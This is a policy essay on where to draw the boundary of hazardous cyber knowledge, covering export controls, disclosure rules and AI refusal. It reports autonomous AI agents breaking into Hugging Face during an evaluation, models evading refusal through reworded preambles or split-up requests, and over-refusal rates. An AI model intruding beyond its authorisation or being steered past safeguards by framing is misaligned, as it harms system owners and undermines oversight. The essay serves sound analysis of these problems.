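# Where the boundary of hazardous cyber knowledge should be drawn, and by whom

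## What makes cyber knowledge hazardous?

Hazardous cyber knowledge is information that would help someone break into, damage or take over computer systems they have no right to use. Governments, software makers and security researchers have argued for decades about how much of it should be shared, and AI companies joined them once their models could find and exploit flaws in real software. Almost all of this knowledge also helps the people who protect those systems, so anyone who wants to restrict the dangerous part has to say where it begins.

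### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do something its owner does not allow. (The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, lists more than a dozen definitions in its glossary, most of them variations on "weakness".) An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect, such as running commands on the machine. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that a vulnerability is real, and is usually not a reliable exploit.

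A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. NIST's *zero day attack* describes the vulnerability more loosely, as "previously unknown". A penetration test is an attack on a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. CSTA's *Penetration Test*, a glossary entry for computer science teachers, calls it an "authorized, simulated" attack. Dual use means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

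*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026), a benchmark of 430 vulnerabilities for testing AI models, illustrates the terms with a 2016 flaw in the web programming language PHP. An analysis of the flaw explains which error the programmers failed to handle, a proof of concept makes PHP crash, and a public exploit gives the attacker a command line on somebody else's server. *CyberDualEval* also notes that public collections of such code use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, which is a problem for any rule that relies on either word.

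### Why defenders need offensive knowledge

A report of a flaw may be wrong, and so may the patch. The most direct way to check both is to try to trigger the flaw before and after patching. Saebo and colleagues scored proofs of concept this way, passing one only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the patched one. Penetration testers go further and use working exploits, because their clients want to know how far a real intruder would get.

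People cleaning up after an attack also need this material. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents, later found to be OpenAI's own in a security evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted AI help with a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, but commercial providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands and exploit code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and did in hours what would usually take days. The company added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

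### Knowledge, facts, tools and acts

A boundary could go around any of four things. General knowledge covers how a type of flaw arises and how attacks work in principle. Specific facts concern one system, such as which version of a product contains a certain flaw. Tools are code that does something when run. Acts are what people, or AI agents, do to actual machines.

A single request can move through several of these as it grows. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal et al., 2026) starts with a user who asks a model to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities. The answer is a set of specific facts, and Linder and colleagues rate its contribution to an attack as minimal. If the user also asks for an exploit for each flaw, the model produces tools. If the user then asks the model to find targets and run the exploits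 against them, the model is carrying out the attack. Linder and colleagues suggest an organisation might allow assistance while prohibiting execution, though they leave that distinction for future versions of their framework.

Knowledge is comparatively easy to distinguish from tools. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, argue that an attacker can run executable code as it is but must still work out how to apply security knowledge. They had five AI models sort 3,133 requests into "code" and "knowledge". All five agreed on 69.3% of the requests, and their overall agreement was 0.876 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

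Separating code from knowledge may put the boundary in the wrong place, even if the distinction is easy to apply. Knowledge of where to find an unpatched flaw in hospital equipment seems much more worrying than a few lines of code that crash a test program.

### One flaw at four levels

An invented case makes the comparison easier. Suppose that a widely used library, meaning shared code that many other programs include, has a memory-safety flaw, an error in how the program handles its memory. Someone could describe the flaw at four levels of detail:

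1. How this class of flaw arises.
2. Which function in which version of the library has it.
3. A proof of concept that crashes the program.
4. A dependable exploit with delivery, that is, with a means of getting it to the target.

Level 1 is general knowledge, level 2 is a specific fact, and levels 3 and 4 are tools. The act begins when someone uses a tool on a machine without permission. Real vulnerability reports vary in much the same way. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a long-established centre that handles such reports, describes some reports that only warn of a flaw in a named product and others that include proof-of-concept code.

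The step from level 3 to level 4 can be large. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* reproduces a widely used scale on which proof-of-concept code "may require substantial modification by a skilled attacker", while functional code works in most situations where the vulnerability exists. The engineering association IEEE notes that modern operating systems have defences that force attackers to chain several smaller weaknesses.

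Saebo and colleagues tried to measure how much a proof of concept helps in writing a full exploit. Three security experts scored each proof of concept from 1 (it shows only that the flaw is reachable) to 4 (it achieves the attacker's aim, or nearly does). Two open-weight AI models then attempted to write full exploits, with and without a proof of concept to start from. Score-4 proofs of concept raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, and the other's from 21 to 26. At score 3, successes rose from 14 to 17 and from 11 to 18, out of 24. The researchers saw no successful exploits on nine score-1 tasks that they had added specially. However, they had no working exploit for those nine tasks to begin with, and some of the flaws may not lead to one, so this result is weaker than it looks.

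Demonstrating a flaw is easier to separate from exploiting it in the invented example than in many real ones. Level 3 of the invented flaw, a plain crash, belongs at score 1. The experts put 273 of the benchmark's 430 proofs of concept at score 3 or 4, partly because some flaws let an attacker run commands directly, so that demonstrating the flaw is almost the same as exploiting it.

### What the hazard depends on

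The first factor is specificity, because more specific information leaves the attacker less work. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this "sufficiency". It ranges from publications that contain everything an attacker needs to those that still require the attacker to invest heavily in skills and resources. Level 1 of the invented flaw leaves the attacker nearly all the work.

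Information also does less harm if attackers would have it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reason that the people who gain most from a disclosure are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. The location of a previously unknown flaw helps such people much more than a textbook account of memory errors, which mostly covers what they already know. But Shevlane and Dafoe reject one popular version of this argument, that publishing is harmless because another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make.

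The hazard also changes over time. Level 2 knowledge is most dangerous while the flaw is a zero-day, and loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed a fix. In the current version of the scale that CERT/CC reproduces, a vulnerability's rating depends on whether exploit code is public and whether anyone has reported attacks, so the rating can change even when the flaw does not. The hazard of general skills can change too. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, observes that today's advanced capability may become commonplace defensive practice.

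The hazard also depends on the target. Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical requests for ways to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. Both fall in the same stage in models that divide an attack into stages, but security experts rated the Windows request low-risk and quite common among legitimate users, and the Cisco request medium-risk and quite uncommon.

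### How this differs from biology and chemistry

Software is unusual in that people can fix its vulnerabilities. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, which fully resolves the vulnerability, and that automatic updates can spread it with little effort. By contrast, some biological viruses resist vaccination (HIV had no vaccine when they wrote), and no one can patch the human body against a poison. Attackers are also more likely to find a software flaw on their own than to make a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing a software vulnerability often favours defence, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a fix.

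That condition has become harder to meet. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, which means exploitation routinely starts before a patch exists. This average covers only flaws that attackers did exploit, which are a minority. Physical requirements also limit misuse less in software than in biology. A would-be poisoner with perfect instructions still needs materials and a laboratory, while a level 4 exploit needs a computer and is free to copy.

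So a cyber boundary has to move faster than a biological one, and it will get in the way of more legitimate work. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of that expert report, states that it is difficult to restrict harmful cyber uses without slowing defensive innovation.

### Five tests for a boundary

1. Does it catch what does harm? An attacker can cut a large operation into small requests that each look innocent. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run with the help of an AI model, as a case where this worked. A boundary that considers one request at a time can miss the whole.

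2. Does it spare defenders? Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed-weight models, which users can reach only through a provider. Five refused every high-risk request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones, including every low-risk proof of concept.

3. Can a person or machine apply it consistently? The three experts who scored proofs of concept for Saebo and colleagues gave identical scores in only 52.5% of pairwise comparisons, though 82.4% of the pairs fell on the same side of the line between safe and risky. Young and Moody's AI judges agreed more closely, but on a simpler question with two possible answers, and models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Wording can also sway a model: Linder and colleagues found three leading models that refused a request under one preamble and carried out the identical actions under another.

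4. Can it be updated in time? If exploitation starts before the patch, a list that a committee revises once a year will be out of date for any particular flaw. It might still work for general categories, which change more slowly.

5. Is someone answerable for it? Somebody should have to explain where the line is, hear complaints and correct mistakes. Hugging Face could at least take its complaint to the providers that had blocked it. A boundary with no identifiable owner leaves a defender with nobody to ask.

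### Four things that need a boundary

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has specific knowledge or abilities. Developers choose a forget set, which covers what the method tries to remove, and usually a retain set, which covers what it tries to keep. The boundary divides the two sets, and developers must draw it before they know who will use the model or why. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model may rebuild a removed ability from the harmless knowledge it keeps, so putting level 4 in the forget set and level 1 in the retain set may not be enough. A little further training on a small dataset may also restore what developers removed, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

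When a model refuses a request, it keeps its knowledge but declines to help. Developers typically write a policy, then train the model on examples of requests that it should accept or decline. The policy and the examples together form the boundary. If they are too broad or too vague, the model over-refuses, which means it turns away legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. It learns where the boundary lies from labelled examples or follows written instructions that define it. To a user, a block can look just like a refusal by the model. Saebo and colleagues traced 99.5% of the closed-weight models' recorded refusals to providers' filters or to automatic switches to another model. In 12 cases, the refusal came after the AI agent had left a working proof of concept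 or exploit in its workspace.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, not what it will agree to do. The five models that refused everything risky scored zero on risky tasks, but those scores don't measure their skill. Evaluators need a boundary to decide which tasks count as dangerous and how much success is too much. Multiple-choice tests such as the WMDP benchmark check for hazardous knowledge, while tasks that require a working exploit check for the ability to build a tool. Many companies set their thresholds at "significant" help to attackers with little expertise, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must still judge for themselves what "significant" means.

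## Can an export-control list define it?

An export-control list names things that companies may not send abroad without a government licence. The main international list has covered some hacking tools since December 2013, so governments have more than a decade of experience writing a cyber boundary into law. The list works passably for products that companies sell to police forces and spy agencies, but much worse for knowledge. Governments eventually exempted much of the information that defenders share with one another.

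### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is an agreement among 42 states to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Its members include the United States, Russia, Japan and most of the EU. Maurer (2016), in *Internet Freedom and Export Controls*, calls it voluntary and nonbinding, and says no member can veto another's exports. But all members must agree to any change to the control lists, and they decide on changes at a plenary meeting each December.

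Each state then puts the agreed list into its own law, which takes time. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025), which binds all EU member states directly, appeared on 14 November 2025. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) dates the Wassenaar list behind it to 5 December 2024, so the European list was eleven months behind Wassenaar's when it took effect. Less than three weeks later, Wassenaar's members updated their lists again, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

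In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the entries into a national list. At least 22 states that belong to neither Wassenaar nor the EU also use one of their lists, according to *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026). But the guide reports that states interpret the same entries differently and vary in how willing they are to refuse a licence.

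Emailing software abroad or explaining a controlled technique over the phone can count as an export. US rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", which matters to any university laboratory with foreign students.

### Why spyware joined the list

The cyber entries came out of a human rights scandal. After the uprisings of 2011, the archives of fallen Arab governments revealed how much surveillance equipment those governments had bought from Europe and North America. A French company had supplied monitoring equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) reports that FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, was allegedly used against 77 computers in Bahrain, some belonging to human rights lawyers. Maurer recounts that France and Britain,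 both criticized for allowing such exports, each proposed an addition to the list. Wassenaar's members adopted both additions in December 2013.

The addition backed by France covers systems that monitor internet traffic across a network. It caused little trouble because a product must perform every function in the entry to be covered, and the Bureau expected only five or six systems to qualify. Nearly all of the argument that followed was about Britain's addition, on intrusion software.

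### The definition, clause by clause

Software has to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. The first is that its makers designed or modified it either to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques that ensure code runs safely. One such technique is address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker can't easily find them. Another is sandboxing, which limits what a program can access.

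The second condition concerns what the software does once it is past them, and there are two ways to meet it:

- It extracts data from the device, or modifies data on it. Spyware that copies messages from a phone does this.
- It changes a program's "standard execution path", the sequence of instructions that the program would normally follow, so that the program runs instructions from outside. An exploit that makes a server obey an attacker does this.

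Notes to the definition exclude several kinds of product, including debuggers, which programmers use to step through a running program and find mistakes, and tools for reverse engineering, which means working out how finished software functions. The notes also exclude copy-protection software and software for tracking lost devices.

All this defines intrusion software, but the list doesn't control intrusion software. It controls what surrounds it. In the 2013 text, the controlled items were:

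- systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software;
- "technology" for developing intrusion software, where technology means technical information and know-how;
- software and technology for developing the controlled products themselves.

British officials explained the two steps to Privacy International. If the list covered intrusion software itself, researchers could not freely exchange malware samples, and anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might need a licence. The drafters wanted to control the tools that a company like FinFisher's maker sells with its spyware, such as fake websites and fake updates that install it on a target's computer.

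As a result, exporting the know-how for writing an exploit requires a licence, but exporting the exploit itself does not. People who want to restrict cyber knowledge usually assume the opposite, that code is more dangerous than explanation.

### Ordinary tools that fit the wording

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues argue in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (2014) that the definition describes everyday programming. They compare the techniques it covers to a carpenter's saws and hammers. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, rewrites other programs in memory so that they run a developer's added code. Programmers use it to debug, monitor and patch software, and malware writers use it too. Some servers have to run all day, so engineers patch them without switching them off. The patching tool must first search memory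 for the parts that ASLR, a protective countermeasure, has moved, so in a literal sense it defeats that countermeasure.

The exclusion for debuggers names whole products, so it may not cover their parts. The part of a debugger that interrupts a running program is also useful on its own, and Bratus and colleagues think a judge might well decide that this part, without the usual windows and buttons, isn't a debugger.

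Detours is one of the weaker examples. It does change execution paths, but the definition also requires that software be specially designed to evade antivirus programs or defeat protections, and it is hard to see that Microsoft designed Detours for that. Automatic exploit generation is a much stronger example. A program searches software for bugs and writes a working exploit for each one that allows it, which developers want because it proves which bugs are dangerous and which can wait. Its whole purpose is to generate exploits, so its description alone is almost enough to bring it under the controls.

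Bratus and colleagues also doubt that anyone can separate a program from the tools that produce it. As software matures, programmers move work out of programs and into shared libraries, and then into tools that write code automatically. An exploit-writing technique that followed this path would start out uncontrolled and become controlled at some point, but nobody could say when.

They propose to control "exfiltration software" instead, meaning roughly software that sends people's data out of a device or network without informed permission. That would suit the original aim of protecting dissidents, since spyware that sends no data back is of little use to a government. It would also avoid restricting debugging and patching. But it is too narrow as a general boundary for hazardous cyber knowledge, because someone can shut down a hospital's computers without taking any data out of them.

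### The American proposal of 2015

EU states had the new controls in force by the start of 2015. The United States got as far as a proposal on 20 May of that year, in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a notice in the government's official journal. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The Bureau stated that the controlled products included penetration-testing tools that use intrusion software, and that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It also planned to presume a refusal for any product with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". (A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence deep inside a system.)

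Security researchers took this to mean that they would need permission to do their jobs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed to a Bureau official's remark that the rule would cover software used to help develop zero-day exploits for sale (EFF, 2015). Researchers use the same software to write academic proofs of concept, which in EFF's view differ from those exploits only in not being for sale.

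The Bureau tried to calm people with a list of questions and answers, which Bratus (2015) quotes at length in a public comment on the proposal. The answers distinguish fairly precisely between kinds of knowledge about a flaw. Exploit samples, proofs of concept and information on how to find a vulnerability, what causes it or how to test it would need no licence. A licence would be needed for unpublished information on how to make an exploit that "can reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures", or how to prepare it for delivery.

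This is close to a line between levels 3 and 4 of the invented flaw, and it is probably the best attempt at a technical boundary in the episode. Bratus objected that defenders need the information it would restrict. Software makers prioritize flaws that attackers can still exploit reliably despite modern protections, so this is the information they most want. A maker who receives only a sample of exploit code has to rediscover how it works, and may write a patch that blocks the sample but leaves the underlying flaw.

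The answers had other awkward results. Toolkits for generating exploits would need a licence even though the individual exploits in them would not. So would transfers inside a single company. Bratus quotes Iván Arce, a co-founder of the security company Core Security Technologies, on a foreign subsidiary that wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. Headquarters owns a testing tool that can do it, but sending the tool abroad requires a licence, which may take weeks, and attackers won't wait. Meanwhile the Bureau reported that malicious software designed to destroy data or systems fell outside the definition of intrusion software altogether. (Deleting data looks a lot like modifying it, so this reading is debatable.)

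Hall (2016), in *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, quotes a Commerce Department official who counted more than 260 comments on the proposal, "virtually all of them negative". Google, Cisco and Symantec campaigned against it, and over a hundred members of Congress signed a letter asking the White House to intervene. On 1 March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, announced that the United States had asked Wassenaar's other members to drop the control on technology for developing intrusion software. The Bureau stopped trying to amend its own proposal and returned to negotiating the international text.

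### Did the controls ever cover exploits?

Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls on spyware, thought much of the alarm came from misreading the controls. It said they had never restricted research into exploits, or even their sale, because the list does not cover intrusion software itself. The Bureau's officials had told it that they intended this too. It conceded that the American text lacked clear protections for research, and that an exploit used in a product like FinFisher might fall under the technology entry.

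Britain seemed to show that a milder reading could work. It had applied the controls since the start of 2015, and its officials told Privacy International that reporting a vulnerability needed no licence. They also said the controls did not cover zero-days, vulnerability scanners or tools for unlocking phones. But Vupen, a company that sold exploits to governments, insisted that all exploits now needed licences. Privacy International wrote to the company several times to ask why and got no answer.

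Vupen's reading has since gained support. Bromley and Brockmann report that some governments treat transfers of vulnerabilities and exploits as controlled, and they cite British guidance from August 2015, only months after the milder account. One official told them that the controls cover exploits unless they are part of vulnerability disclosure, and a company that develops exploits for use in spyware said much the same. Privacy International was right about how the drafters built the list and what regulators said at the time, but "exploits were never covered" no longer reliably describes practice. After more than ten years, people who apply or obey the list still disagree about something as basic as whether it covers exploits.

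### The repair

Wassenaar published the renegotiated controls in December 2017. *Information Security Controls* (2021), the Federal Register notice that brought them into US law, describes three changes.

The first change narrowed the wording from products for the "operation" of intrusion software, or "communication with" it, to products for its "command and control". Bratus had complained that the old wording covered malware sandboxes, the sealed environments in which defenders run captured malware and watch what it does. Sandboxes communicate with malware but don't command it, so the new wording shouldn't cover them.

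Another change exempts technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". This was a compromise, since the United States had asked for the technology control to be removed entirely. Both definitions depend on who receives the information. Disclosure means identifying a vulnerability, reporting it to people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with people responsible for dealing with it. The exemption clearly covers a researcher who explains an exploit to the software's maker, but it may not cover one who explains it to a friend at a foreign university with no fix in prospect.

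The last change exempts software that only provides updates, if the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises them. This addresses part of the complaint about patching.

The American rule of October 2021 adopted all three and added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which lets exporters skip the licence in most cases. Its conditions are intricate:

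- It never applies to a small group of embargoed countries.
- It generally doesn't apply to government users in a much longer list of countries of concern, with some carve-outs for incident response in places such as Israel and Taiwan.
- For private users in the more sensitive of those countries, it is available for disclosure and incident response. It is also available for most of the intrusion-software items if the recipient is a bank, an insurer, a hospital or a subsidiary of an American company.
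- It is unavailable anywhere if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's authorisation.

The final condition is the most relevant to drawing a cyber boundary, because permission separates a penetration test from a break-in. The 2013 definition did not mention permission. ACE makes it central, but can do so only because an exporter usually has a contract, a named customer and some idea of what the customer wants.

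The Bureau estimated that the rule would lead to only 170 new licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. About 50 of these would come from the new intrusion-software entries, compared with 1,010 shipments that could use ACE. These figures may be unreliable, because the Bureau had no data on the new categories and extrapolated from information technology exports in general. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls ACE "highly fact-specific" and says it will probably help with only a narrow set of transactions. A small company may well need to pay a lawyer to find out whether it needs a licence.

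The rule was due to take effect on 19 January 2022, but Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022) reports that the Bureau moved the date to 7 March. That was more than eight years after Wassenaar's members agreed on the controls.

The revised entries are still in the Wassenaar list of December 2025, and it is still unclear what they cover. Bromley and Brockmann point to companies that find vulnerabilities and write exploits to test a client's defences. If the work doesn't end in a report to the software's maker, it may not count as disclosure, and the exemption may not apply. States also disagree about software that customers use over the internet without downloading it. Some may treat access as an export and others may not. This matters for AI models, which many people use this way, and the question became more practical in June 2026, when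 a US directive put export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

### Has the list curbed spyware?

Answering this well would require knowing how many licences exporters requested, how many applications governments refused, and whether abusive governments ended up with less spyware. Little of this information is public. The EU began publishing more detailed figures only in January 2025. Bromley and Brockmann note that just 14 member states supplied data for 2022 and 2023, and that readers cannot tell which country approved or refused exports to which destination. The EU also has a "catch-all" control for unlisted surveillance products that may be used for repression, but nobody has reported any use of it since 2021.

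Bromley and Maletta (2025) nevertheless conclude in *Export Controls and Spyware* that export controls and sanctions have had "significant results". Their reasons are mostly about what the controls allow governments to do. Governments can use licence applications to record who sells what to whom, refuse exports, and prosecute companies that don't apply. Bromley and Maletta also count 188 companies in 31 states that make spyware and other surveillance tools. About 68% of these companies are in the 43 states that have promised to use export controls against abuse, so about a third are outside those states.

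Individual decisions have been less encouraging. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, was the kind of seller the 2013 entries were meant to cover, yet Maurer cites testimony that Italy gave it a blanket licence to export worldwide. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), a report on the EU's rules, finds that surveillance exports to abusive governments continue. The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026) reports that at least six member states were involved. That may be an undercount, since only about half of the 27 governments answered the group's information requests, according to Quartz (2026). In June the group also published *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026), although licences don't prove that anything was shipped.

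The global spyware market has grown in recent years. It might have grown faster without export controls, but there is no good evidence that the controls reduced sales to the worst customers.

The definition is to blame for only some of these failures. When Bulgaria licenses a surveillance product, the exporter has recognised that the product is on the list and asked for permission. The list has correctly identified the product, and the government has chosen to approve the export. In other cases the definition is at fault. Bromley and Brockmann mention reports of companies exporting phone-searching tools that fell just short of the listed technical standards and therefore needed no licence. Hackers for hire can often avoid the controls too, because they sell a service and may never send a controlled item across a border.

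### Published information is exempt

Wassenaar's general notes deliberately exclude technology and software "in the public domain", along with basic scientific research, which leaves the largest gap in the list. US rules likewise don't apply to published software or technology, and the Bureau's 2015 answers confirmed that this includes information released at an open conference. The exclusion protects open research and relieves governments of the hopeless task of licensing what anyone can already read.

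It doesn't protect all exchanges between defenders. Bratus points out that researchers often work under confidentiality agreements with a manufacturer, and that speakers at security conferences earn money from private training courses whose materials they never publish. Secrecy is sometimes the responsible choice, such as when a flaw affects power stations and a fix will take years. In such cases, unless the disclosure exemption applies, the rule restricts people who keep dangerous details private more than people who post them online.

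Publishing an exploit also makes it more dangerous, because many more people can use it, yet export law stops applying to it at the same moment.

This exclusion is decisive for AI because language models learn mainly from public text, including textbooks, research papers, vulnerability databases and a great deal of exploit code. Almost all of this text counts as published. A developer who used the export list to choose a forget set for unlearning would find very little in the training data to forget, even though the model might have learned enough from that data to write a reliable exploit.

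Suppose a model finds a new flaw and writes a toolkit for exploiting it. The toolkit is unpublished, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, and a user who sends it abroad may need a licence. The list can therefore apply to a model's output even though it excludes nearly everything the model was trained on.

### The invented flaw under the current rules

Suppose a researcher in the United States wants to send unpublished information about the memory-safety flaw to someone in another country. The table uses the 2021 US text, and the Bureau's 2015 answers where that text is unclear.

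| What the researcher sends | Does it need a licence? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: how this class of flaw arises | No | Very little, since textbooks already explain it |
| Level 2: which function in which version | Probably not, because it is information about a vulnerability | Some governments treat private transfers of vulnerabilities as controlled |
| Level 3: a proof of concept that crashes the program | No, because a plain crash takes no data and runs no outside instructions | A version that also starts another program could count as intrusion software, but the list doesn't control intrusion software itself |
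| Level 4: the exploit alone | Not on the wording of the list | Some governments treat exploits as controlled |
| Level 4: a tool made to deliver the exploit | Yes, unless an exception such as ACE applies | The recipient, the country and the purpose |
| Level 4: unpublished notes on making the exploit dependable | Yes, unless an exemption or exception applies | Publication, or sending the notes to people who will fix the flaw |

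The rule treats the first three levels much as one would hope. Its treatment of each part of level 4 depends on the transaction. The researcher needs no licence to send the notes to the library's maintainers so that they can fix the flaw. A penetration tester who takes the delivery tool to a foreign bank, with the bank's permission, can probably rely on ACE. A broker who sells the same tool to a foreign intelligence agency probably can't, because the broker has every reason to know that the agency will use it without permission. If the broker sells it to another American in the United States, there is no export and the rule doesn't apply, whatever the buyer intends, although laws against hacking might.

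The code is identical in all of these cases. A licensing officer can ask for the buyer's name, the contract and the intended use, and can refuse if the answers are bad. An AI model that receives a request for level 4 usually has only the request and whatever reason the user chooses to give. Training data provide even less, because a passage of text contains no information about who will eventually use it.

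## What line do vulnerability disclosure rules draw?

Researchers who report software flaws, and the companies that fix them, had their own rules for sharing dangerous knowledge long before Wassenaar's members exempted "vulnerability disclosure" from export controls. These rules limit who may know about a particular flaw, and for how long, rather than restricting whole topics. A researcher may have to keep a flaw secret in March but be free to present it at a conference in May.

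### How a coordinated disclosure works

In a coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately, and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Suppose that a researcher finds the invented flaw in the shared library, writes to its maintainers and hears nothing. The researcher can take the flaw to CERT/CC. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* and its guidance for reporters describe roughly these steps:

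1. CERT/CC decides whether to accept the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time.
2. It contacts the maker, and a 45-day clock starts at the first attempt.
3. If the maker replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a patch and warn "downstream" vendors, which are companies that build the library into their own products.
4. The maker or CERT/CC gives the flaw a CVE number, its entry in a shared catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CERT/CC sends a draft of its notice to the maker, the researcher and the downstream vendors.
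5. All of them publish.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day deadline for publishing a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. If the product's maker never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream vendors, sends the maker a reminder and publishes anyway.

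Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the fix arrives in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. If it doesn't, the team publishes them on day 90 (Google Project Zero, 2019; policy page last updated July 2025). A maker that commits to a fix within two weeks after the deadline can get 14 extra days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

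The rules differ as much on who may be told about a flaw as on when. CERT/CC may tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including makers of unaffected products, its sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero normally tells only the maker, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. The security company VulnCheck allows 120 days, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also lets it give its customers the details while the maker is still working on a patch. The customers are supposed to use the details for defence, but giving paying customers early knowledge of an unpatched flaw fits poorly with keeping it confidential.

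The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors should receive vulnerability reports and publish advisories, but it leaves the timing of disclosure to the people involved. Small projects often work this out by email. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns volunteers that GitHub's form for private reports has no field for a disclosure date, so they have to agree on one with the reporter.

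Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Willis (2025), announcing the change, explained that makers of components such as chips often have a fix ready long before phone companies put it into an update, and that the notice lets those companies know to ask for it. The change was introduced as a trial, but Google Project Zero was still adding flaws to its *Reporting Transparency* list in November 2026, including some in Apple products with deadlines in late January 2027.

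### Full disclosure and secrecy

Supporters of full disclosure want researchers to publish everything immediately, so that users can protect themselves and makers cannot stall. Some makers would prefer that nobody publish until they are ready. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline annoyed both camps when it was introduced in October 2000. Alan Paller, a security trainer, told Government Technology that waiting helped attackers "because the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he also thought CERT/CC could not have satisfied everyone. CERT/CC did keep one fixed limit based on content. It would not distribute exploits, reasoning that few people benefit from having them compared with the number harmed when attackers use them.

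Project Zero bases its case for deadlines on the experience of Google's researchers, who had let makers choose the disclosure date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Since February 2015, Project Zero has reported 1,927 flaws under its deadlines. Makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. These figures don't prove that deadlines caused the improvement, since makers also got better at patching for other reasons, and a report from Google may get more attention than one from a student.

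Project Zero also argues that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers, because its reports usually cover only one of the flaws an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could have found another way in. This was a good argument when that work took an expert weeks, but it is weaker now that open-weight models can turn many proofs of concept into full exploits, as Saebo and colleagues found.

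Rescorla (2004) asked a more awkward question in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* He compared a researcher who finds a flaw and has it fixed and published with one who tells nobody at all. Let P be the damage from attacks after publication, while users are still installing the fix, and S the damage from secret attacks if criminals find the flaw first. Let r be the chance that they do. Publication costs P for certain. Silence costs r × (S + P), since a flaw that criminals use eventually becomes public too. So publication is better only if

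r > P / (S + P)

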